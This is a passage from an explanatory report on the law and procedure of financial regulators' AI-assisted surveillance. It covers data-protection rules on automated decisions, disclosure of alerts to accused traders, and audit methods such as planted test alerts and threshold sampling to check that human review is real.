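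The bank that wants to appoint her has none of these rights, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. A bank that is inspected because of its risk score must rely on ordinary administrative law. A financial adviser who trades under their own name is a person, so they can have different rights from an adviser with the same score who trades through a company. EU bodies, including the ECB, follow a separate regulation, 2018/1725, whose Article 24 closely matches Article 22 of the GDPR.

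Regulators have begun to enforce these rights with large fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August for deactivating drivers' accounts without human intervention. Some deactivations were temporary, imposed while Uber suspected fraud, but drivers could not earn money during them. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews. A financial authority that let software suspend an adviser's permission to work "pending review" would face the same objection.

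In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. An organisation could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

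The UK has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, has used the same test since February 2026. This matters to the FCA because it also prosecutes crimes.

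The ICO explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind it

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked, and human involvement in designing the system is not enough either. In the ICO's example of a decision that meets the criteria, a time clock flags an employee for lateness and a manager reviews the records before issuing a warning.

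The draft's list does not mention time. A well-trained supervisor with full authority could meet most of the criteria while having only nine seconds to review each letter. The duty to take the data into account should rule this out, but it would be much easier to enforce if the ICO asked how long a proper review takes.

In the takeover case, the test has to be applied to each step separately. The ICO uses "decision" broadly to include conclusions that may influence later action, so a statistical score could qualify. A fixed rule might not, because software that simply applies a human's rule may not be making a decision itself. Putting the man on a list has no immediate effect on him, so it is probably not a "significant" decision. Opening a formal investigation probably is, because he then has a legal duty to answer questions. A fine certainly is, and the ICO names fines as an example.

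An agent could therefore close alerts with only sample checks without breaching the rule, at least where closing an alert does not significantly affect the suspect. To issue fines with the same level of checking, it would need the safeguards for automated decisions.

A person subject to a significant automated decision is entitled to information about it, and can contest it and ask for human intervention. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft guidance calls for information specific to the decision. These particular rights do not apply if an official has meaningfully reviewed the case. Authorities therefore have an incentive to add a human reviewer, because they can then owe the person less explanation of their software, so somebody needs to be able to test whether the review was real.

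The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The guidance was still a draft in August. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains that the ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Until the code is in place, a court could disagree with the ICO about what "meaningful" requires.

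### Whether the EU AI Act covers supervisors' tools

The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves, with the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

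Awareness is a modest goal, since the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received a warning and still followed the discriminatory system. Article 14 is more useful on design. An interface that made rejecting an alert much more work than accepting it would be hard to reconcile with a real ability to disregard the output.

Most supervisors' tools, however, are probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and some law enforcement tools, but not financial supervision. The list therefore doesn't cover software that ranks banks by risk or reads their recovery plans.

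Tools that profile people are harder to classify. The list covers profiling by law enforcement authorities when they detect or investigate crimes. According to an introductory passage in the Act, this should not include systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings, or those used for the administrative work of financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspected money laundering. A market regulator that imposes administrative fines could argue that its position is similar, although the passage does not mention market regulators.

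Insider trading can lead to either an administrative fine or a criminal trial, and nobody knows which when the alert appears. A tool intended for administrative cases might therefore supply the first lead in a criminal one. If the authority also investigates crimes, the cautious course would be to treat software that profiles individual traders as high-risk.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date is the relevant one for supervisors. The Act does not bind the FCA in its work in the UK, though Article 14 is a reasonable checklist for any authority buying a tool.

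### Reasons, the file and the right to be heard

Financial supervisors also have older duties that apply whether or not they use AI. The accused usually has a right to know the case against them, see at least some of the evidence and reply before the authority decides. The table shows how the details differ.

| | ECB supervisory decision | FCA penalty | SEC fine for securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
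| Chance to reply | Comments before the decision, or soon after it in an emergency | Representations to the Regulatory Decisions Committee after a warning notice | Usually a written reply to staff, then a trial |
| Reasons | The main facts and legal grounds | Reasons in both the warning and decision notices | A complaint sets out the allegations, but a jury need not explain its verdict |
| Access to documents | The file, except confidential information | What the FCA relied on, and other material it thinks might undermine its decision | Relevant documents that are not privileged |
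| Independent challenge | EU courts, with an optional internal review first | Upper Tribunal | Federal court, with a right of appeal |

The ECB may base its decisions only on facts and objections on which the parties could comment. If it rejected a director in a fitness review because her score was high, it would have to give the parties a chance to comment on the score. If it cited only a court judgment against her, it might classify the score as an internal document, which its rules allow it to treat as confidential. She could then respond to the judgment without learning why the ECB had looked for it.

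The FCA's duty is wider in one respect, because it must disclose material that might undermine its decision even if the committee never considered it. But the test is whether the FCA itself thinks the material is undermining, and somebody has to know that the material exists. If an agent had filed the newspaper article as irrelevant, a member of staff might never have formed an opinion about it. The FCA can also withhold material about other people that it used only for comparison. A score that compares the man with thousands of traders may be based largely on such material.

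At the Upper Tribunal, the FCA must also disclose documents that could reasonably help the case the accused has put forward. By then, he would have told the tribunal about the newspaper rumour, so the FCA would have a reason to search for other people who had acted on it.

The accused has the broadest tools in US court proceedings, including the right to demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, though lawyers' preparatory work is usually protected. In the SEC's internal proceedings, staff must make much of the investigation file available. They can withhold internal memoranda, but not documents containing material evidence in the accused's favour.

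AI creates a particular problem with the reasons an authority gives for its decisions. English courts are wary of reasons produced after somebody challenges a decision, because an official may unconsciously tailor them to the challenge. Sales thinks the same concern should apply to automated systems, although judges may sometimes have to accept later explanations from a system that cannot give them immediately. A language model can write a convincing justification for any score in seconds. If the committee adopted that text, the reasons in the notice might not be why anyone had decided to fine him.

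The rights in the table belong mainly to people facing a formal decision. To challenge the opening of an investigation, the man would need judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the FCA acted lawfully but does not decide the case afresh. He would have to bring his claim promptly, and within three months at most. Courts are also reluctant to interrupt investigations. Sales adds that judicial review normally involves no order to disclose documents and no oral evidence. Courts rely instead on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly, which is of limited use if its officials do not know why the software chose him.

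### Whether the authority must disclose the alert

Suppose the case had ended with a fine. The man asks why the FCA noticed him, and the FCA refuses to say. Its argument would run as follows:

1. A penalty must rest on evidence that proves the breach.
2. The alert is only a lead, and the FCA did not use it as evidence.
3. A fair procedure lets the accused answer the evidence against him.
4. The FCA therefore does not need to disclose the alert.

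This position has considerable merit. A recorded call in which the man's sister-in-law told him about the bid would prove the same thing whether the FCA found it through software, a tip or luck. Authorities also routinely protect informants, and few people would consider a fraud conviction unsafe merely because the investigation began with an anonymous letter.

But the third step is too narrow, because people also have a right not to be singled out unlawfully. Suppose two groups of 1,000 advisers each contain 50 who are breaking the rules. The software sends examiners to 200 advisers in the first group and 20 in the second, and they find ten offenders in the first and one in the second. All 11 penalties are correct, yet the first group has received ten times as many as the second. If the groups differed by nationality, the evidence in each file would not reveal the unequal treatment.

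Courts have struggled with this. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution on grounds of race must produce some evidence that similar people of another race were not prosecuted before they can demand the government's files on the point. Those files may be where that evidence is. English law puts more of the burden on the authority. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the police from their equality duty, which also applies to the FCA.

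A trader who broke the rules is still guilty if the tool's selection was biased. A court might reasonably uphold the fine and order the FCA to repair the tool, but it can do this only if somebody discovers the bias.

The second step can also fail, because the alert may contain evidence that helps the accused. In the takeover case, the software's list might show that 300 other people bought the shares for the first time on the same Thursday. That would support the man's claim that he was acting on Wednesday's newspaper. An investigator who kept only the entry about him would have thrown away some of the man's best evidence.

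A tribunal may also need the alert to judge the remaining evidence. Suppose only one innocent trading episode in 100,000 looks as suspicious as the accused trader's. That seems damning if an investigator came across the trader's purchase by chance. But if software searched a million episodes for that pattern, it would find about ten innocent ones. A tribunal that did not know about the search could easily overestimate how unlikely an innocent explanation was.

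The FCA's best reply is that disclosure helps people evade detection, since a trader who knows the threshold can stay below it. This is a strong reason to keep thresholds secret, but a weaker one for other facts. For example, a buyer whose sister-in-law is a deal adviser cannot easily remove that link, even after learning that the software looks for it. The list of 300 buyers also reveals little about how to avoid a future alert, although the FCA would have to protect the other buyers' identities.

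### What the SyRI judgment adds

In February 2020, a Dutch court considered the government's argument that publishing the risk model used in System Risk Indication (SyRI) would let people adjust their behaviour to evade detection. SyRI let government bodies combine personal data on matters such as work, taxes, housing and debts to find possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. When the secret model flagged somebody, analysts reviewed the result before reporting the person as worth investigating. The government also argued that a report was only a starting point.

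The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it did not impose a penalty. The government did not have to notify the people it reported on, and neither they nor the court could check how the model worked. This made it impossible to rule out discrimination, especially as the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

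The judgment is a serious obstacle to treating alerts as mere leads, because the court ruled against SyRI even though its alerts came before any sanction and a human reviewed them. However, it does not require authorities to publish every threshold. The court weighed SyRI's safeguards as a whole, and it might have accepted some secrecy if an independent body had examined the model. Market surveillance also differs from combining a family's tax, housing and benefit records, because traders know that their market is regulated and the data mostly concern their trades. A court might therefore accept more secrecy about an insider-trading tool, although the case for secrecy weakens as authorities add social media or family links.

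An authority can disclose different things to different people. To the public, it could disclose what kinds of data its tools use and which decisions they influence. From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations to do something similar by describing in their privacy policies how computer programs make or inform decisions that significantly affect people. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, gives guidance in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

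An accused person needs more information than a privacy policy gives. The FCA could tell him that software had selected his trade, describe the pattern it found and hand over anything that supported an innocent explanation. If the threshold or code mattered to his defence, the tribunal could let only a few lawyers and experts see it. Sales expects cases about automated systems to need such "confidentiality rings" and more expert evidence, and warns that this will be expensive. Someone with modest savings may be unable to pay an expert to examine the code, so the simpler disclosures are likely to help him most.

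If the FCA drops the case before a warning notice, as in the earlier example, the man does not receive even those. He can ask for the personal data the FCA holds about him, but UK law lets a regulator withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice its work. The FCA could no longer argue that disclosure would harm its investigation of him, but it could still argue that disclosing the alert would reveal its methods.

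## Procedures that keep the human review real

Most of the man's legal rights begin only after someone at the FCA decides to pursue him. Until then, his protection depends on how the FCA reviews its own alerts. The seven steps below show how it could handle the takeover alert if it appeared again. The combination is a suggestion, not FCA practice, although the law already requires some of the steps in certain settings.

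| Step | Failure it should prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool for a stated purpose | A tool for ranking trades becomes the reason for investigating people | US rules require it for high-impact federal AI |
| Log the model version, threshold and data | Nobody can reconstruct why the alert appeared | International bodies recommend keeping such records |
| Record a first judgement before showing the score | The analyst starts from the machine's answer | Researchers have tested it on the public, not on supervisors |
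| Search for innocent explanations | The analyst collects only what supports the alert | Researchers have tested a similar idea on students, and English criminal investigators must do it |
| Write reasons for following or overriding | Agreeing becomes the easy option | Proposed for alerts |
| Add a second reviewer before intrusive steps | One person's mistake starts an investigation | EU law will require it for some biometric matches |
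| Separate the decision-maker from the investigators | Investigators judge their own case | UK law requires it for FCA penalties |

### The takeover alert, handled again

The FCA has approved the tool only for ranking trades that an analyst will then examine, so a manager cannot cite the score as a reason to investigate the man. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US agencies to write down the purpose and expected benefit of their most consequential tools. An approval process can cover only the tools that managers know about. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a 2025 report by central bank risk managers, suggests analysing network traffic to find "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without telling the IT department.

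When the alert appears, the system saves the model version, the threshold, the data and the full output, including the 300 other people who bought the shares for the first time that Thursday. Saving the output matters because the authority may be unable to run the old model again. The SEC's *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the agency may have no access to the code or weights of the commercial AI it uses.

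Rules on official records do not guarantee that such a log survives. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a record that a US agency must keep. That depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on the material in a decision. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules. Agencies may also destroy some intermediate records as soon as the next version exists. That is reasonable for most drafts, but an AI summary that left out the newspaper article could be destroyed once the analyst's memo had replaced it. An authority that wants to learn from such errors needs a stricter policy of its own.

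The analyst first sees only the man's trades and account history, and records whether they justify an inquiry. The score and the AI summary appear afterwards. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's advice about ingredients in meals. One was to ask people for their own answer first. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so an authority should expect complaints from its analysts.

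Independent judgement is harder in surveillance because analysts can infer from a trade's presence in the queue that the software picked it. The FCA could weaken this clue by mixing in some trades that the software did not flag. It could also compare each analyst's first and final judgements. If analysts always switch to the software's answer, their review has no effect on the outcome.

Next, the analyst works through a list of innocent explanations: news before the trade, other new buyers, the man's earlier investments, and whether he had just received money. The analyst records each search, even if it finds nothing, and this time finds Wednesday's rumour. A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues supports this exercise. Students with strong views on the death penalty judged research on it less one-sidedly when told to ask whether they would have reached the same verdict if the study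 had found the opposite. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. An analyst could similarly ask, "What would I think of this trade if the software had cleared it?" Under the code of practice for criminal investigations in England and Wales, investigators should already follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, but an analyst sorting alerts has not yet begun a criminal investigation.

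The analyst then writes two or three sentences of reasons, whether opening an inquiry or closing the alert, so that neither choice takes less effort. Because a language model could write these reasons, they must refer to an original document that the analyst has opened. For example, "Hundreds of people bought after Wednesday's article, and he had sold a flat that month" would be enough, but "High score and unusual purchase" would not.

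If there had been no article, the analyst might have recommended a formal investigation. A second reviewer would then read the trading records before reading the analyst's conclusion. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, catches 70% of mistaken recommendations. Together they miss 9%. If the second reviewer relies entirely on the first one's memo, they miss 30%, even though two people have signed the file. For some biometric identification systems, the EU AI Act will similarly require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

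UK law requires at least one of the people deciding on a penalty to have had no direct part in establishing the evidence. The Regulatory Decisions Committee meets this requirement. But the separation would achieve much less if the committee relied on a case summary from the same AI agent that had helped the investigators, so the committee's own staff should search the original file.

### Why the override rate misleads

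An authority needs to know whether these steps work, and the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate of 2% could mean the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A higher rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
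|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions after review | 920 | 820 |

Without any review, 900 decisions would have been correct. Team A improves on that result and Team B makes it considerably worse, even though they override the machine at the same rate. The important figures are how many wrong recommendations reviewers correct and how many right ones they overturn.

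In live work, an authority usually does not know which recommendations were wrong. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, suggests comparing a model's output with inspection results. This is useful for firms that get inspected, but when an analyst closes an alert, there is usually no inspection.

Breaking the override rate down by type of firm or time of day can still reveal problems. If analysts reject alerts about large banks twice as often as equally strong alerts about small brokers, that may indicate selective adherence. If overrides almost stop after four in the afternoon, the analysts are probably tired. An authority could also record how often analysts open the original trading data, although once analysts know they are being tracked, some will open the data without reading it.

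### Planting wrong alerts

Regulators can test directly whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting deliberate mistakes in the cases they review. Airports have tested screeners this way for years, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

At a market regulator, a small team outside the surveillance unit could prepare 60 files on innocent trades and plant them among the real alerts. Each file would have a high score, a persuasive AI summary, and evidence that contradicted both. One might contain a newspaper article about a takeover rumour, and another a record showing the trader had bought the same share every month for three years. Analysts would know that the regulator ran such tests, but not which alerts were planted. The team would remove a planted alert before anyone contacted a firm about it.

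Suppose the analysts accept 12 of the 60, an error rate of 20%. With so few tests, chance has a large effect on the result. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, runs from 12% to 32%. With 240 tests and the same error rate, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

The result describes the team and should not go into anyone's appraisal, because one analyst's results are much less certain. An analyst who accepted two of ten planted alerts would also have an error rate of 20%, but with an interval from about 6% to 51%. The team's interval also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If most of the mistakes came from one analyst or one type of file, that interval would be too narrow.

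A 20% error rate does not by itself prove automation bias, since analysts might have misjudged the same files without any software. The team could test this by giving the 60 files to other analysts without the score or summary. If those analysts wrongly recommended an inquiry in only three cases, the advice would appear to have added 15 percentage points to the error rate, with an interval of about 3 to 27 points. That would give the authority good reason to change how it presents the advice. If both groups did equally badly, the authority would need to examine training, workload or the files.

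The team should plant copies of errors that the tool has made in real cases, because obvious mistakes will make the reviewers look better than they are. It should also plant some files in which the evidence points to abuse but the score is low. An analyst who had learned to reject every alert would get all 60 innocent trades right but get these files wrong.

### Looking for abuses that the system missed

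Planted alerts test the reviewers, but an authority also has to look for real abuses among the cases that the software did not flag. Even if it checks 500 of these at random and finds no abuse, many abuses could remain. If a share *p* of unflagged cases were abusive, the chance of finding none in 500 would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The clean sample therefore makes a rate above 0.6% unlikely, but a rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 abuses in a million unflagged cases.

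Random sampling would work even less well in the earlier trading example. At the stricter threshold, the software missed 40 of the 100 abuses, leaving them among 999,440 unflagged episodes. A random sample of 500 of those episodes would have a 98% chance of containing none of the missed abuses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would need to check about 72,000 episodes, which would take 18,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

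Checking cases just below the threshold is much more productive. In that example, lowering the threshold would have flagged about 9,529 more episodes, including 30 of the missed abuses. A random sample of 500 from this group has about an 80% chance of including at least one of these abuses. If the sample contained two, the authority could estimate that the whole group contained about 38 (2 × 9,529 ÷ 500). Senior officials could use this rough estimate to help decide whether to move the threshold.

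The other ten abuses scored so low that even the looser threshold would have missed them. They might involve a scheme the model had never seen. Sampling near the threshold cannot find these abuses, so the authority still needs the random sample, along with complaints and tips. All of these checks assume that the reviewer would recognise abuse, and a reviewer who finds nothing in 15 minutes may just have needed more time.

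### What the official frameworks require

The main official frameworks give more detail on approving and managing AI tools than on testing the people who review the results. They also differ greatly in legal force. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank report to the G20, covers 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies and is explicitly not intended as a "how to" guide.

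| Framework | Who has to follow it | What it asks of human review |
|---|---|---|
| BIS report | Nobody; it advises central banks | Experts treat AI output as a draft and check it |
| IMF paper by Bains and colleagues | Nobody; it advises supervisors | Humans stay in the loop for decisions that AI supports |
| World Bank report by Boeddu and colleagues | Nobody; it advises supervisors in poorer countries | Supervisors keep final authority and can explain their decisions |
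| OMB memorandum | US federal agencies, including independent regulators | Trained operators, suitable oversight, and human review and appeal where appropriate |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government departments and some other public bodies | A public description of how people review the tool's output |

Of the three advisory documents, the BIS report gives the most practical advice on who should check what. It proposes ten actions, including an AI committee, an inventory of tools, regular monitoring and a process for reporting incidents. It also adapts the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Staff who use a tool manage its risks, separate risk and compliance staff set standards and challenge the tool's users, and internal auditors examine the whole arrangement. Under this model, the risk staff could plant the deliberately wrong alerts that test reviewers, and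 the auditors could check that the tests were hard enough.

Bains and colleagues recommend starting with a test called D.A.T.A., for data, autonomy, technology and accountability. It has four yes-or-no questions about whether the authority has valuable and rare data, whether employees can use the data to create solutions, whether the authority's technology can provide the solution, and whether the solution complies with laws and ethics. Each yes earns a point, and four points predict success. Researchers developed the test for big-data projects, and it doesn't cover whether anyone would notice a wrong output. An unlawful tool could still score three, which means only that the project needs "critical adjustments". Supervisors should treat legality as a condition for starting.

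The paper's suggested performance measures have a similar problem. One measure is an increase in the number of loan files reviewed each day, which a team could achieve by reading less of each file. An authority that adopts this measure should also track how many planted errors the team catches.

In World Bank guidance, Dohotaru and colleagues expect people to keep deciding all critical matters, but foresee full automation of processes that need no professional judgement. The guidance leaves open which processes those are, so somebody has to classify each one, and any process wrongly classed as needing no judgement loses its human reviewer. Dohotaru and colleagues also disclose that generative AI drafted some sections of their paper and that the Bank reviewed them for accuracy, but not which sections these were or what the reviewers corrected. This lack of detail is a common weakness of assurances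 that a human has checked something.

The US memorandum has the most force of the frameworks in the table. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, classes it and its predecessor as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures. The memorandum applies to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and covers AI that agencies use to carry out enforcement. It probably doesn't apply to FINRA, which runs much of the surveillance of US share trading, because FINRA is a private body.

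The memorandum's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy or access to credit. An agency cannot take a tool out of this category just by adding a human reviewer. It must test the tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess the people who operate it, and stop using it if it does not comply. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum does not specify how to assess operators, but planted alerts would be a good way to do it.

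The phrase "principal basis" is very open to interpretation. The SEC could argue that alerts from ARTEMIS, its insider-trading software, only prompt an inquiry, and that the evidence is the basis for any action. The government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The same reasoning would exempt most surveillance tools. Agencies must normally presume that AI is high-impact if law enforcement uses it to identify criminal suspects or assess the risk individuals pose, but they can rebut that presumption in writing.

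The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably have exempted Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided a yearly income by 26. Agencies can waive requirements for a particular tool if, for example, compliance would unacceptably obstruct critical operations, but they must normally publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a trader could not use it to challenge an alert.

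Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the required practices. The SEC published its plan seven months before that deadline, so the plan cannot show whether the SEC met it. At the time, the SEC had set up a governance group, which the memorandum did not require, and was designing a process to collect a list of every use of AI from its divisions. It still planned to develop ways of documenting the required practices and handling waivers, and to review how it would shut down a tool that did not comply. In October 2026, its web page still offered this plan and an inventory for 2025, though the memorandum requires a new plan only every two years.

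Under the UK standard, a department that uses an algorithm with a significant influence on decisions about the public publishes a record naming the tool's owner and describing its role, its data, how staff review its output and how people can appeal. The FCA is independent of ministers and funded by fees from firms, so it is less clearly covered than a ministry. If the FCA published a record for its surveillance tool, the man would at least learn that the tool existed and that analysts checked its alerts. He would also need the results of the planted tests to learn whether the checks worked.

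### Suspending a tool and reopening old cases

A tool that passes its tests in January can fail by summer. Suppose a supplier's update on 1 March stops the FCA's tool from reading news feeds, so it no longer lowers the score of trades that follow a public rumour. In September, an analyst notices that every alert that week has the same innocent explanation.

Somebody must have the power to suspend the tool immediately, and it should not be the head of surveillance alone, who may have targets to meet. But switching the tool off completely would leave the market less protected and benefit insider traders. The FCA could return to the February version or use a simple rule while the supplier repairs the tool. This works only if the FCA has kept the old version and some staff still know how to work without the new one.

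Suspending the tool protects only people it has not yet flagged. The BIS report calls for a policy on investigating AI incidents and finding their root causes, but an authority should also review the cases the fault affected. With a good log, the FCA could find every alert since 1 March. Suppose there were 280, leading to 40 inquiries, three formal investigations and one fine. Staff should start with the fine and the investigations, because these are doing the most harm. People who did not work on the original cases should review the evidence without seeing the scores.

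The FCA should tell the people under investigation about the fault, since it may help their defence. Contacting everyone behind the other alerts would probably cause unnecessary worry, so publishing the number of affected alerts may be enough. The fault might also have hidden real abuses by pushing them down the ranking, so staff need to sample the trades that the tool did not flag in those months. Developers should remove any mistaken results from the training data so that the next model does not learn from them.

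Re-examining past decisions can uncover many errors, as Michigan's unemployment agency found. Between 2013 and 2015, it used software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. When the agency later reviewed the cases, it found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But involving staff clearly did not make the process safe. The state repaid money it had wrongly collected, though by then some of the accused had gone bankrupt.

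### The price in time and secrecy

These procedures take a lot of staff time. In the trading example, the basic review of the 560 alerts at the stricter threshold took about 140 hours. The other figures here are rough assumptions.

| Extra work | Hours |
|---|---|
| First judgement, search for innocent explanations and written reasons, at 10 minutes an alert | 93 |
| Review of 60 planted alerts, at 25 minutes each | 25 |
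| Checks on 500 random and 500 near-threshold cases, at 15 minutes each | 250 |
| Second review of the 82 cases that analysts keep open, at an hour each | 82 |
| Total | 450 |

The workload more than quadruples, to about 590 hours. This is less than a quarter of the 2,520 hours that the looser threshold would have required for a basic review alone. More than half of the extra time goes to checking unflagged cases, and this time need not rise with the size of the market. A random sample of 500 gives almost as precise an estimate of the missed rate in ten million cases as in one million. A small authority will find the extra work harder to manage, but it could share test files with others that use the same software.

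The delay from a second review can matter more than the staff hours it takes. If a suspect is about to move the profits abroad, a regulator cannot wait several days for a second reviewer. It could let one senior official act immediately and require an independent review within two working days. Without a firm deadline for that review, staff may come to treat every case as urgent. One example the BIS report gives of a practice to prohibit is publishing an AI-generated document without proper review because the matter is urgent.

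Authorities also have good reasons for keeping parts of the system secret. The SEC asks its divisions to identify uses of AI to leave out of the public inventory because disclosing them would conflict with the law or government policy. A regulator should also keep the detailed results of its near-threshold checks secret, to avoid helping evaders. But publishing that analysts accepted 12 of 60 wrong alerts would be of little use to an insider trader, who cannot choose which analyst will read the file or how carefully. The authority may still prefer not to publish such an embarrassing result, which is a reason to let an outside auditor see all of them.
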